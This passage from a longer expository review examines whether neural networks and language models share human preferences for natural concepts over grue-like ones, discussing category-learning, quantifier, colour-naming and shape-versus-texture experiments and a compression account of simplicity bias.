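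People and the network both learned a category from a well-known 1978 experiment. They trained on 9 of 16 objects, each with four features, and then classified all 16. Across the objects, the network's answers explained 95 per cent of the variation in people's answers. For one object left out of training, people chose category A 20 per cent of the time, and the network gave that category a probability of 19 per cent. A standard network's answers explained none of the variation.

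That contrast is weaker than it sounds. The standard network gave every object the same probability, 52 per cent, including the ones it had trained on, so it had learned almost nothing from its brief training. Its answers therefore do not show which category it would have extended after learning the examples. The bee experiment, which used much longer training, found that ordinary networks learn categories in a human-like order without any such practice.

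Shepard's types also had nearly the same order of difficulty for the practised network as for people. With some settings, type II was harder than type III for the network, as it was for the model that supplied its practice problems.

The most revealing case is one where the practised network matched people's responses poorly. In a 1982 experiment with eight training objects, category A contained those whose third and fourth features matched. This rule has the same logical form as type II and grue. People and the network both learned to classify the training objects almost perfectly. But for all eight unseen objects, people tended to choose the category that followed the matching rule, while the network tended to choose the other category.

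| Unseen object | Third and fourth features match? | People choosing A (%) | Network's probability of A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Yes | 66 | 14 |
| 0011 | Yes | 64 | 32 |
| 0100 | Yes | 64 | 30 |
| 1011 | Yes | 66 | 38 |
| 1110 | No | 36 | 66 |
| 1101 | No | 36 | 79 |
| 0110 | No | 27 | 53 |
| 1001 | No | 30 | 63 |

The network's answers still explained 56 per cent of the variation in people's answers across all 16 objects, so this reversal is not visible in the overall score. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the network had practised on too few categories with such long formulas. People did not all agree on these objects either. But the case shows that a network can learn the same examples as well as people do, even after practice on a model of human preferences, and still extend them differently. It also shows that people sometimes extend a rule with the form of an exclusive-or.

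### New words in a prompt

A large language model can learn a category from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, through what researchers call in-context learning. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, used this method to teach models the invented word "bnik". In one example, there are 15 apples, Alice has 10 of them, and Alice therefore has "bnik" of the apples. After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model had to judge a new case.

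The researchers built the possible meanings from comparisons, multiplication, "and" and "or", and measured complexity by counting these operators. "Fewer than 5" has one, and "between 5 and 10" has three. They tested 18 meanings at each of five levels of complexity, with 1,000 prompts per meaning, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.

As the number of operators rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 83 to 66 per cent for the smaller Gemma model and from 90 to 74 per cent for the largest Qwen model. Correlations between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96. Each correlation uses only five averages, and the one for the largest model narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. All the prompts also used the same template.

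Wang and colleagues see a bias whose general trend is similar to the one Feldman found in people, but they did not give people the same problems. Their method also removed the pairs of meanings most relevant to grue. "More than 5" and "more than 5 but not 7" differ at a single number, so a model that has learned either one would score almost the same on both. When two meanings were that close, the researchers kept only the simpler one. The results therefore show how easily the models learned various meanings, but not whether they would favour a meaning over its grue-like neighbour.

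In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested which of two rules GPT-4 would follow. Each prompt contained labeled rows of five to seven bits. In one set of prompts, two rules fitted every example: "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits". The rules disagreed on the final row, and GPT-4's answers mostly followed the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers matched that rule more often, so it could make some use of the more complex rule.

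This kind of test can distinguish two rival concepts, but the simpler rule also used the bit in the most prominent position. A preference for copying the first item could therefore produce the same answers as a preference for short formulas. A stronger test would vary the position of that bit.

The same researchers trained small transformers from scratch to see where such a preference might come from. In some training sequences, each symbol depended only on the one before it (first-order), and in others it depended on the previous three (third-order). With three possible symbols, a first-order rule has 6 adjustable probabilities and a third-order rule has 54. Every first-order sequence also fits some third-order rule, but when the trained transformers received a new first-order sequence, their predictions matched the first-order statistics.

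Bayes' rule explains why this is the best response to such a mixture. A third-order rule can produce many more kinds of sequence, so it assigns less probability to any particular simple one. If both kinds of rule are equally common in training and fit a sequence equally well, the first-order rule is more probable. When the sequence really is third-order, the third-order rule's better fit eventually outweighs this penalty.

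Transformers trained only on third-order sequences did not show this preference and used third-order statistics even on first-order sequences. The two groups of transformers differed in their training data, so at least this form of simplicity preference came from training on both simple and complex problems, as it did in the networks that chose between shapes.

Choosing between two rules is easier than proposing good ones. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked models to propose rules that explain observations about invented kinds of creature. They arranged the kinds in a tree, as cats are a kind of mammal, and hid some of the facts. In an illustration with real animals, a model is told that several rats and squirrels are mammals. The single rule "all rodents are mammals" explains these observations, which would otherwise take two rules, "all rats are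 mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals."

The study tested seven models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4. With a single hidden fact and a one-level tree, the models generally found the intended explanation more than 80 per cent of the time. With several hidden facts and deeper trees, they often found an explanation that covered all the observations but was not the simplest. Some answers gave an observation as its own explanation. The reasoning models did better than Meta's older Llama 3, but they too found valid explanations more often than the simplest ones.

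The researchers also scored how economical each valid answer was. In the illustration, the best answer has three statements with nine explanatory uses in total, an average of three each. Another valid answer has five statements with ten uses, an average of two, so it scores 2/3. The less economical answers still used ordinary concepts. They usually generalised too narrowly, as in "all rats are mammals", rather than switching at an arbitrary boundary. Fine-tuning a small model on similar problems also helped, raising its rate of finding the simplest explanation by 1.5 to 11 percentage points. Newer models may do better without this training.

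### Does human text entrench concepts?

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, can also change which of two rules the model favours later. Alex Warstadt and colleagues tested this in 2020 with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They pretrained versions of it on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

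They then trained each version to classify sentences for which a grammatical rule and a surface rule gave the same labels. For example, every positive sentence might have a main verb in the "-ing" form and also contain the word "the". In the test sentences, the two rules gave different labels. Versions with little pretraining could already represent the grammatical features but tended to follow the surface rule. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words favoured the grammatical rule with some regularity.

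People can notice both kinds of feature, so the surface rules are ordinary alternatives, not hidden statistical patterns. A person asked to sort sentences might even sort them by whether they contain the word "the". Training on more text changed which of the two available features the model relied on.

Goodman's entrenchment depends on a predicate's record of past use. Learning to predict text gives a language model a similarly long record for its features, because each prediction strengthens the features that helped and weakens those that did not. The form of the main verb, for example, helps in many sentences, and a model that has used this feature billions of times may come to rely on it in a new task.

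Goodman offered entrenchment as an alternative to simplicity, but in a network the two may be hard to separate. Pretraining changes the internal features that later training starts from, much as adding a column for grue changes the input code. Once a model has a convenient internal feature for the form of the main verb, a rule based on that feature is simple for that model. Past use would then affect the model's choices by changing which rules are simple for it.

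The experiments with prompts cannot separate the two ideas either. "Bnik" is a made-up word, but Wang and colleagues built its possible meanings from comparisons such as "more than" and nine familiar fractions, including a half and three quarters. People have often expressed the meanings that have short formulas in that vocabulary. A model's preference for "more than half" over a rule with four more operators could therefore come from its shorter formula, from its frequent use in the training text, or from both.

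A better test would keep formula length constant and vary the concept's history of use. Researchers could train two models on sets of texts that differ only in that speakers in one set routinely use a grue-like word, make predictions with it and report that the predictions succeeded. If entrenchment matters, the model trained on that set should extend the grue-like concept more readily than the other from the same new examples.

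## Quantifiers and colour words: natural meanings against invented ones

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually chose the categories themselves. Human languages offer independent evidence of which concepts people find natural, because speakers everywhere have single words for some meanings but not for others that are just as easy to define. Linguists call a property of meaning that all languages share a semantic universal. Some researchers have trained networks both on meanings that follow these universals and on invented ones that break them. These experiments are the closest existing test of whether networks favour human-natural concepts.

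### Three properties of quantifiers

The best-studied universals concern determiners, words such as "every", "some" and "most" that come before a noun. Linguists call the meaning of such a word a quantifier. "Most cats are pets" relates a set A (cats) to a set B (pets), and the meaning of "most" determines which pairs of sets make the sentence true. *Learnability and semantic universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2019) discusses three properties that simple determiners seem to have in every language.

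| Property | What it requires | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Adding Bs can change the answer in one direction only | at least 4 | at least 6 or at most 2 |
| Quantity | Only the sizes of the sets matter | at least 3 | the first 3 |
| Conservativity | Bs that are not As make no difference | not all | not only |

For example, "many" is monotone. If many people in Amsterdam ride a heavy bike to work, then many people there ride a bike to work. "Every" is conservative, since "every student passed" means the same as "every student is a student who passed". The invented determiner "equi" is not conservative. "Equi students are at the park" means that the number of students equals the number of people at the park, so checking it requires counting people who are not students.

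English can express every meaning in the last column with a phrase, but no known language has a simple determiner for any of them. The same seems to be true of "not all" and "at most 3", which obey the universals. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik reply that the universals only limit which meanings a single word can have. The experiments therefore compare meanings that obey the universals with meanings that violate them, and not all of the natural meanings have a word. The usual statement of the monotonicity universal also allows combinations such as "exactly three", which combines "at least three" and "at most three".

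### What networks learn first

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik used LSTMs, networks that read their input one item at a time and keep a running memory. Each scene had up to 20 objects. The input gave each object's type (A and B, only A, only B, or neither) and which of two new words the sentence contained. The network had to judge whether the sentence was true of the scene. The researchers balanced true and false examples and set aside 30 per cent for testing. They ran each comparison about 30 times and recorded when accuracy on the test scenes rose above 95 per cent and stayed there.

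| Obeys the universal | Breaks it | Learned faster | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 4 | at least 6 or at most 2 | at least 4 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| at most 3 | at least 6 or at most 2 | at most 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| at least 3 | the first 3 | at least 3 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| at least 3 | the last 3 | at least 3 | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| not all | not only | neither | 0.28 |
| most | more As than Bs | neither | 0.45 |

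They included "the last 3" because LSTMs can lose information about early items, which might have made "the first 3" hard to learn for an unrelated reason. "The last 3" was even harder, and they had to lower the threshold to 93 per cent because many runs never reached 95.

The monotonicity results fit the preferences described in earlier sections. As the number of As that are Bs increases, the answer for "at least 4" changes once and the answer for "at least 6 or at most 2" changes twice. The networks were quicker to learn the function that changes less often.

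But this comparison cannot show whether networks avoid categories with gaps. Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026) point out in *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals* that "at least 6 or at most 2" is true exactly when "between 3 and 5", which has no gap, is false. The two should be equally hard to learn for a network that treats "true" and "false" alike.

### Networks as thermometers

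A handful of word pairs might not be representative. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) describe a larger 2025 study in which Christopher Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld generated a wide range of quantifiers from a formal grammar and calculated each one's degree of monotonicity. Suppose we know whether a sentence is true of either a scene or some version of it with fewer Bs. The degree is the share of our uncertainty about whether the sentence is true of the scene itself that this knowledge removes. "Some" scores 1, "between 3 and 5" about 0.75 and "an even number of" only 0.001. Quantifiers with a higher degree were easier for both LSTMs and transformers to learn.

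In the 2025 data, ease of learning predicted the degree of monotonicity much better than formula length did, and adding formula length improved the prediction very little. Monotone quantifiers also tend to have shorter formulas, which might otherwise have explained the result. Ease of learning and formula length can differ, as with "an even number of", which has a short formula in any language with an operator for remainders, but whose answer changes with every object added. The comparison may favour learning somewhat, because the degree of monotonicity is calculated from the pattern of true and false answers across scenes, which is also what the network learns from.

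Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose using networks as "cognitive thermometers" to measure how easy a meaning is to learn. Networks can train on far more examples than people can, and they start without a language that already obeys the universals. The researchers conjecture that the order of difficulty is roughly the same for all sufficiently general learners, and that the universals follow this order. They accept that the no-free-lunch theorems make the conjecture false across all possible meanings, so it can hold only for some natural range of them, which nobody has yet defined.

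They also argue that ease of learning, unlike formula length, does not depend on a choice of representation. This claim is too strong, because someone still has to decide how to encode the scenes. The results for conservativity show how much that decision can matter.

### Where people and networks part

"Not all As are Bs" is true when the scene contains an object that is only A, and "Not only As are Bs" is true when it contains an object that is only B. The networks received these two types of object as arbitrary symbols, and swapping the symbols turns one task into the other. A network that treats its inputs alike must therefore learn both equally fast on average. The second pair is nearly as symmetrical, because both of its meanings compare the numbers of two types of object.

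People treat the two sets differently. Ramotowska and colleagues taught 372 English-speaking adults a new word in sentences such as "Gleeb of the squares are red". Each person learned one meaning from 84 trials with feedback, then judged 12 new scenes without feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, and the researchers counted 10 or more correct answers as above chance.

| Meaning of "gleeb" | Average accuracy (%) | People above chance (%) |
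|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | 81 | 51 |
| at most 2 | 67 | 30 |
| between 3 and 6 | 67 | 22 |
| an even number | 58 | 22 |
| the first 3 | 70 | 24 |
| the last 3 | 70 | 23 |
| not all | 67 | 43 |
| not only | 53 | 4 |

People, like the networks, did better on "at least 3" than on the meanings that break monotonicity or quantity. The quantity effect was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences in how people approached the task. "At most 2" is monotone, but people did not learn it significantly better than "between 3 and 6" or "an even number", whereas the networks learned "at most 3" easily. People scored only 50 per cent on "at most 2" and "an even number" when a scene contained no objects of the named colour, so some may have learned the meaning but misjudged those scenes.

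People and networks differed most clearly on conservativity. Only two of the 46 people taught "not only" scored above chance. The wording of the sentence seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment by Ramotowska without "of the", people learned "not all" and "not only" about equally well. Adding "of the" forces people to read "gleeb" as a determiner. English doesn't allow "only of the squares", so they may never have considered a meaning like "not only".

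Other studies of conservativity have given mixed results. In 2013, Tim Hunter and Jeffrey Lidz found that children learned "not all" more easily, but they tested only ten children per meaning. Spenader and de Villiers later found no difference in children or adults, but their groups were also small. Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou (2024) found that adults could learn conservative determiners but not ones that depend only on the second set.

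Many linguists now think that conservativity, perhaps the most widely discussed of the three universals, comes from the way grammar builds sentences and has little to do with which meanings are easy to learn. If so, we shouldn't expect a network that receives no grammar to show it. But the network test then misses something important about what people find natural. It gives the same result for "not all" and "not only", yet people who meet the two meanings in an ordinary determiner's position learn one far more easily. A fairer test would give the first noun a special role in the network's input, for instance by selecting the squares before checking their colour.

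### Categories without gaps

A more general universal, convexity, applies to many kinds of word. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a crescent isn't, because the line between its tips passes outside it. Among numbers, "2, 3 or 4" is convex, but "1, 2 or 4" isn't, because it skips 3.

Ramotowska and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults used feedback to work out which numbers of red circles fitted a hidden rule. They learned rules like "3, 4 or 5" faster than rules like "1, 2 or 4". Baboons also found rules without gaps easier, so this preference does not depend on having a language.

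Peter Gärdenfors proposed that every colour word names a convex region of colour space, and Gerhard Jäger's analysis of naming data from languages around the world supported this. *Ease of learning explains semantic universals* (2020), also by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, tested whether convex colour categories are also easier for neural networks to learn. The researchers generated many artificial naming systems, each dividing colour space into seven categories. They measured each category's convexity as the fraction it filled of the smallest convex region containing it. Among whole numbers, for example, the category "1, 2 or 4" would score 3/4 because the smallest convex region containing it also includes 3.

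They then trained networks for a fixed time to name single points in the space, and tested them on new points. In their survey *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) report that accuracy rose with the convexity of the system. Convexity predicted accuracy better than other simple geometric properties, and the result held when they controlled for whether flat boundaries could separate the categories.

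The designers of the colour space arranged it so that the distance between two points matches how different the colours look to a human observer. The networks therefore started with human standards of similarity and added a preference for compact regions. Rotating or stretching the space would keep convex regions convex, but bending it would not. Training the same networks on a bent space would show how much of the match depends on these human standards.

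Convexity also distinguishes green from grue. On a square chart with colour running from blue on the left to green on the right, and the date running upwards with T halfway, green fills the right half, which is convex. Grue fills the bottom right quarter (green before T) and the top left quarter (blue after T), which touch only at the centre. A green stone examined in 2029 and a blue one examined in 2037 are both grue, but a quarter of the way along the line between them is a fairly green stone examined in 2031, which is not. By the measure from the colour study, green scores 1 and grue scores 2/3, because grue fills half the square and the smallest convex region around it fills three quarters.

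A preference for convex regions would thus favour green, provided the axes are colour and date. Replacing colour with grue on the horizontal axis would reverse the preference, as in the two-code example. Even on the original chart, convexity allows some arbitrary boundaries. "Green and examined before T" is convex because it fills a single quarter. An ordinary rival concept such as "polished" is also convex on a chart that includes the stone's finish.

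### Learning speed and choice

These network experiments measure how well or how quickly a network learns a concept when the training data include every kind of case. The quantifier test scenes, for example, came from the same shuffled pool as the training scenes. In the emerald problem, the evidence doesn't include the cases that would decide between green and grue.

Researchers could change the quantifier experiments to test this. If no training scene had more than five red dots, "at most 2" and "at most 2 or at least 6" would agree on every training example. They would disagree only on scenes with six or more red dots, a boundary as arbitrary as T. After training, the researchers would show the network a scene with ten red dots and see which meaning it followed.

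The network would not necessarily generalize according to the meaning that networks usually learn faster. Both meanings give the same labels throughout training, as green and grue do, so which one the network follows depends on how its fitted function continues beyond five dots.

Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021), in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, come closer to testing which quantifiers networks choose. They simulated 300 generations of ten small networks. Each network learned from a limited number of scenes that a network in the previous generation had labelled, then labelled scenes for the next generation. The first generation started with random quantifiers, which are almost never close to monotone. In many versions of the simulation, the average degree of monotonicity rose to nearly 1.

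Each network had to fill in scenes it had not seen, so the result reflects how networks extend a meaning as well as how fast they learn it. But the missing scenes were chosen at random, so the scenes a network did see usually included cases on both sides of any boundary. In theory, when ideal learners sample hypotheses using Bayes' rule and each learns from the previous one's output, the chain ends up reproducing their prior. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note in their survey that no similar result exists for neural networks.

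Studies described by Ramotowska and colleagues give more direct evidence about how people extend new words. Adults who learned a new word for a husky, a labrador and a chihuahua extended it to a beagle. When the examples were a dog and a tree, they treated the word as having two separate meanings instead of extending it to all living things. Giving networks the same examples would let researchers compare choices instead of learning speeds.

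### Are natural meanings just useful?

Languages may also favour certain meanings because they help people communicate. Having more colour words lets speakers be more precise but gives them more to remember. A language is efficient if no other is both simpler and more informative. If efficiency explains the universals, then the existence of a word is weaker evidence that people find its meaning easy to learn.

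In simulations, languages closer to this ideal contained more monotone quantifiers. The evidence for colour is less straightforward. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, compared 17,721 colour-naming systems, including real ones, ideally efficient ones and shuffled versions of both. The correlation between efficiency and convexity was only 0.298.

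To find out why, they built small artificial worlds, most of them with objects in a row. When speakers needed to mention everything equally often, the correlation was 0.934. When they mostly needed to mention the two ends of the row, it fell to 0.288. It was −0.946 in a version where the two most needed meanings were identical but sat at opposite ends, because an efficient language uses one word for both but not for what lies between them. Efficient communication therefore produces convex words only under certain conditions.

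Efficiency may explain real colour words better than convexity does. The 2026 survey by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describes a study in which efficiency better distinguished real naming systems from altered versions, and convexity added little. The survey also reports that Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, stayed close to maximum efficiency as it gained colour words over 40 years.

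Learning and communication could both contribute. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication* (2023) combined the two in a simulation of colour naming and got a result more like human languages than either produced alone. According to the survey, most studies show that one pressure is enough to produce a universal, but not that it is necessary. The survey recommends experiments that remove each pressure in turn.

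However, communication cannot explain all of the evidence. The adults who learned "gleeb" never used it to communicate, yet they still learned "at least 3" better than "an even number". The baboons, which had no words, also found rules without gaps easier to learn.

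## Image classifiers: shape, texture and patterns people cannot see

The learners in the last two sections received a few ready-made features, such as a bee's wing length. An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, typically about 150,000 numbers, and many properties of the photograph can predict its label. Nearly every photograph of an elephant shows both an elephant's outline and its wrinkled grey skin, so "shaped like an elephant" and "covered in elephant skin" fit the training labels almost equally well. Both concepts are easy for people to name, and they compete as "green" and "polished" do, without an arbitrary boundary like the date in grue.

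### A cat with an elephant's skin

To find out whether a network classifies by shape or texture, researchers need pictures in which the two conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of them for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture but replaces its surface patterns with those of another. In the best-known example, elephant skin fills the outline of a cat. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 everyday categories. The researchers told people that there was no right or wrong answer.

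Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of these cases. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, mostly chose the texture. VGG-16 chose the shape least often, in 17.2 per cent of cases, and AlexNet most often, in 42.9 per cent. ResNet-50, which many later studies use for comparison, chose it in 22.1 per cent.

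Texture is often enough to identify an ImageNet photograph. The researchers also tested a version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an outline. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70 per cent of the photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for the full network. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the restricted network was trained and tested on these pictures, its score on the same measure was only 10 per cent. A full ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81 per cent of the conflict pictures. Its architecture was unchanged, so the original preference for texture must have depended on the training data.

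### Problems with the test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test exaggerated the difference between people and networks. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more evidence for the texture than for the shape. It also included colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

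Burgert and colleagues instead removed most of one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. To remove texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves strong edges. To remove shape, they cut each picture into nine or 36 squares and shuffled them. The larger squares leave many parts of an object whole, while the smaller ones break up most of them. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the same pictures. The table shows some results as percentages of each learner's accuracy on the original pictures.

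| Learner | Texture smoothed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people. The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when texture was removed but lost nearly three quarters of it when images were cut into small squares and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on small pieces of shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges between the squares, which could themselves lower a network's accuracy.

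These results are good evidence that convolutional networks can recognise objects with much of the texture removed. But they don't show whether a network classifies by shape or by texture when the two conflict. A network could recognise a smoothed elephant and still classify the cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The conflict test is the right way to measure this, but many of its pictures were hard to interpret.

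Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict pictures. Their agreement about the textures was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues also object to the usual score because it does not show how much a network recognises. A network that identifies 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent.

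A later experiment used cleaner pictures, each showing only a shape or only a texture, and measured where the correct label ranked among all the labels a network could give. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, or about even, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. But the new figure depends on the choice of categories. Ten had distinctive shapes, such as clocks, and ten had distinctive textures, such as strawberries, so the score partly reflects whether a network recognizes clocks better than strawberries. The original experiment probably overstated the difference between people and networks, but the results with shuffled squares still show a large difference for networks with basic training.

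### Newer models

Models trained on much larger collections favour shape more. On the cleaner pictures, Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models trained to generate images also favour shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do.

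On Goodman's account, human-like projection should come with exposure to human language. CLIP's results fit this idea, as do those of *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), in which language guidance shifted standard image networks from texture towards shape. But DINOv2 developed a shape bias without training on captions, so language seems helpful but not necessary.

Language can also affect the choice between shape and texture after training. Many chatbots that accept pictures combine an image network with a language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models the original conflict pictures and asked which category fitted best. The models mostly chose the shape 53 to 74 per cent of the time. Changing only the wording of the prompt could move the figure as low as 49 or as high as 72 per cent.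 Both shape and texture were therefore available to the model, and the prompt influenced which one it used.

A feature's prominence also affects whether a model relies on it. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that when a written word conflicted with the colour of its ink, the models mostly followed the word, as people do. On more realistic pictures, such as a green stop sign, CLIP followed whichever was more prominent, the word or the colour.

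A model can prefer shape to texture without recognising whole shapes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 squares in different arrangements, one showing a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. A model got credit only if it recognised both, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. Of two transformers with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, the one trained on pictures with text scored 78 per cent and the one trained on ordinary labels scored 24 per cent. The best of the 86 models came close to human scores. Training on repainted pictures greatly increased the preference for shape but had little or no effect on this score.

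Infant vision may also contribute to the human preference for shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) started training a ResNet-50 on blurred, low-contrast pictures in weak colour, then gradually improved the pictures to match measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. In the version tuned most strongly for shape, the share of shape choices rose from 34 to 90 per cent. When the researchers tested the three changes separately on another version, contrast had the largest effect. Quine traced human standards of similarity to natural selection, and these results suggest that some of those standards could come from the slow development of eyesight.

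A similarly trained network identified 36 per cent of simple shapes hidden in the layout of scenes, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 21 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some later models also had trouble with outlines. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested models on 1,160 Pokémon characters, shown in colour and as silhouettes. Accuracy fell from 79 to 49 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 65 to 53 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But silhouettes remove the contours inside an object as well as its texture, and these pictures were at most 200 pixels across, so the drop does not measure only how much the models rely on texture.

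### Children and a network learn new objects

Training on ImageNet exposes a network to a million photographs in which texture is useful. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with a convolutional network on invented objects. Each category depended on shape, size or surface pattern. The learners saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs, and then had to pick out new members of the category.

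The table gives the results for pairs that were easy to compare because they differed in few other ways.

| Category defined by | Children, 1 pair labelled (%) | Network, 1 pair labelled (%) | Children, all 6 labelled (%) | Network, all 6 labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100 | 53 | 96 | 80 |
| Pattern | 100 | 68 | 100 | 90 |
| Size | 69 | 91 | 100 | 90 |

With one labelled pair, children found size hardest, while the network found it easiest and did little better than chance on shape. The children already had years of experience with objects and their names, so the comparison can't show that their preference is inborn. The network probably found size easier because a large object covers more pixels than a small one, so even a rough total of the pixel values can separate them. Recognising a shape requires the network to relate pixels to one another.

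### When either feature would do

Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen directly tested the role of this kind of ease in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They used artificial data, including images that varied in shape, texture and colour, that let them control how well each feature predicted the label. In some experiments, two features predicted the label equally well, so a network could succeed by using either.

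The trained networks mainly represented one of the two features. To find out what determined which one, Hermann and Lampinen measured how accurately a linear rule could read each feature from the networks' internal signals before training. The feature that was easier to read at that stage tended to become the dominant one. In some cases, an easier feature even suppressed a harder one that predicted the label more reliably.

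This resembles the two-code example, where the concept with its own column in the data was easier. No feature in a photograph has its own column, but the pixel format and the architecture make some features easier to extract. The learned activation functions described earlier changed which half of a combined image a network relied on.

### The cost of a more complicated rule

If networks always preferred the easiest feature, they would never learn to use a harder one that predicts better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a formula for when they switch. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The learner first has to describe a rule, and then has to correct the rule's uncertain or mistaken predictions. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the expected cost is

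total cost = L + N × D,

where L is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of training examples and D is the excess coding cost. D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule's probabilities differ from the true ones. With few examples, L makes up most of the total, so a short and inaccurate rule can be cheapest. As N grows, the cost of its errors grows too, and eventually a longer and more accurate rule becomes cheaper. The switch happens when N equals the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

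To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the handwritten digit in an image was 5 or more. The digits were red or green, and the images came from two groups. Red went with the label "5 or more" in one group, and green did in the other.

In one set-up, three quarters of the images came from the first group. A network that ignored the digit and answered "5 or more" for every red image would be right 75 per cent of the time, while one that read the digit could always be right. The formula implies that networks should rely on colour when they have few examples and on the digit when they have many.

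In a separate set-up, the digit was the simpler feature. The two groups were equally common, so colour alone could not predict the label. The researchers reversed 15 per cent of the labels, so a network that used only the digit could be at most 85 per cent accurate. They also added a watermark to the last column of pixels, using one of 50 random patterns for each group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group and combine it with the colour to predict every label, including the reversed ones. Networks should therefore rely on the digit at first and switch to the watermark when they have enough data.

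This illustration uses the error rates from the two set-ups but invented description lengths: 50 bits for the colour rule, 2,000 for the digit rule and 20,000 for the watermark rule. Encoding each label takes about 0.81 bits with a rule that is right 75 per cent of the time, and about 0.61 bits with one that is right 85 per cent of the time.

| Simpler rule | More complex rule | Extra description (bits) | Saving per example (bits) | Switch at about |
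|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Digit | 1,950 | 0.81 | 2,400 examples |
| Digit | Watermark | 18,000 | 0.61 | 29,500 examples |

At 1,000 examples, for instance, the colour rule takes 50 + 811 = 861 bits and the digit rule takes 2,000, so the colour rule has the lower total. At 10,000 examples, the colour rule takes more than 8,000 bits, while the digit rule still takes 2,000.

Real networks switched in the predicted order. Marty and colleagues varied the noise and the number of watermarks, and the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks moved from colour to the digit sooner when colour predicted the label less reliably, and stayed with the digit longer when there were more watermarks to memorise. The switch was gradual, however, and networks used both features around the switching point.

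The researchers estimated a rule's description length by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative, then adding up the networks' extra prediction loss on new examples before they had learned the rule. A short rule is therefore one that the network learns from few examples. This avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language, but it makes the measure depend on the network. The experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each of two features on its own can predict which one it will favor when they compete. It does not show that the quickly learned features are the ones people find natural. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

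The watermark rule, "red in the first group and green in the second", has the same logical form as grue, with the group in place of the date. Networks learned it when they had enough examples, so a preference for simple rules doesn't prevent them from learning rules of this form. But their training data included both groups. When all the emeralds date from before T, green and grue both predict every label perfectly and have the same D, so they differ only in description length. On this account, a million more green emeralds from before T would not change the network's choice.

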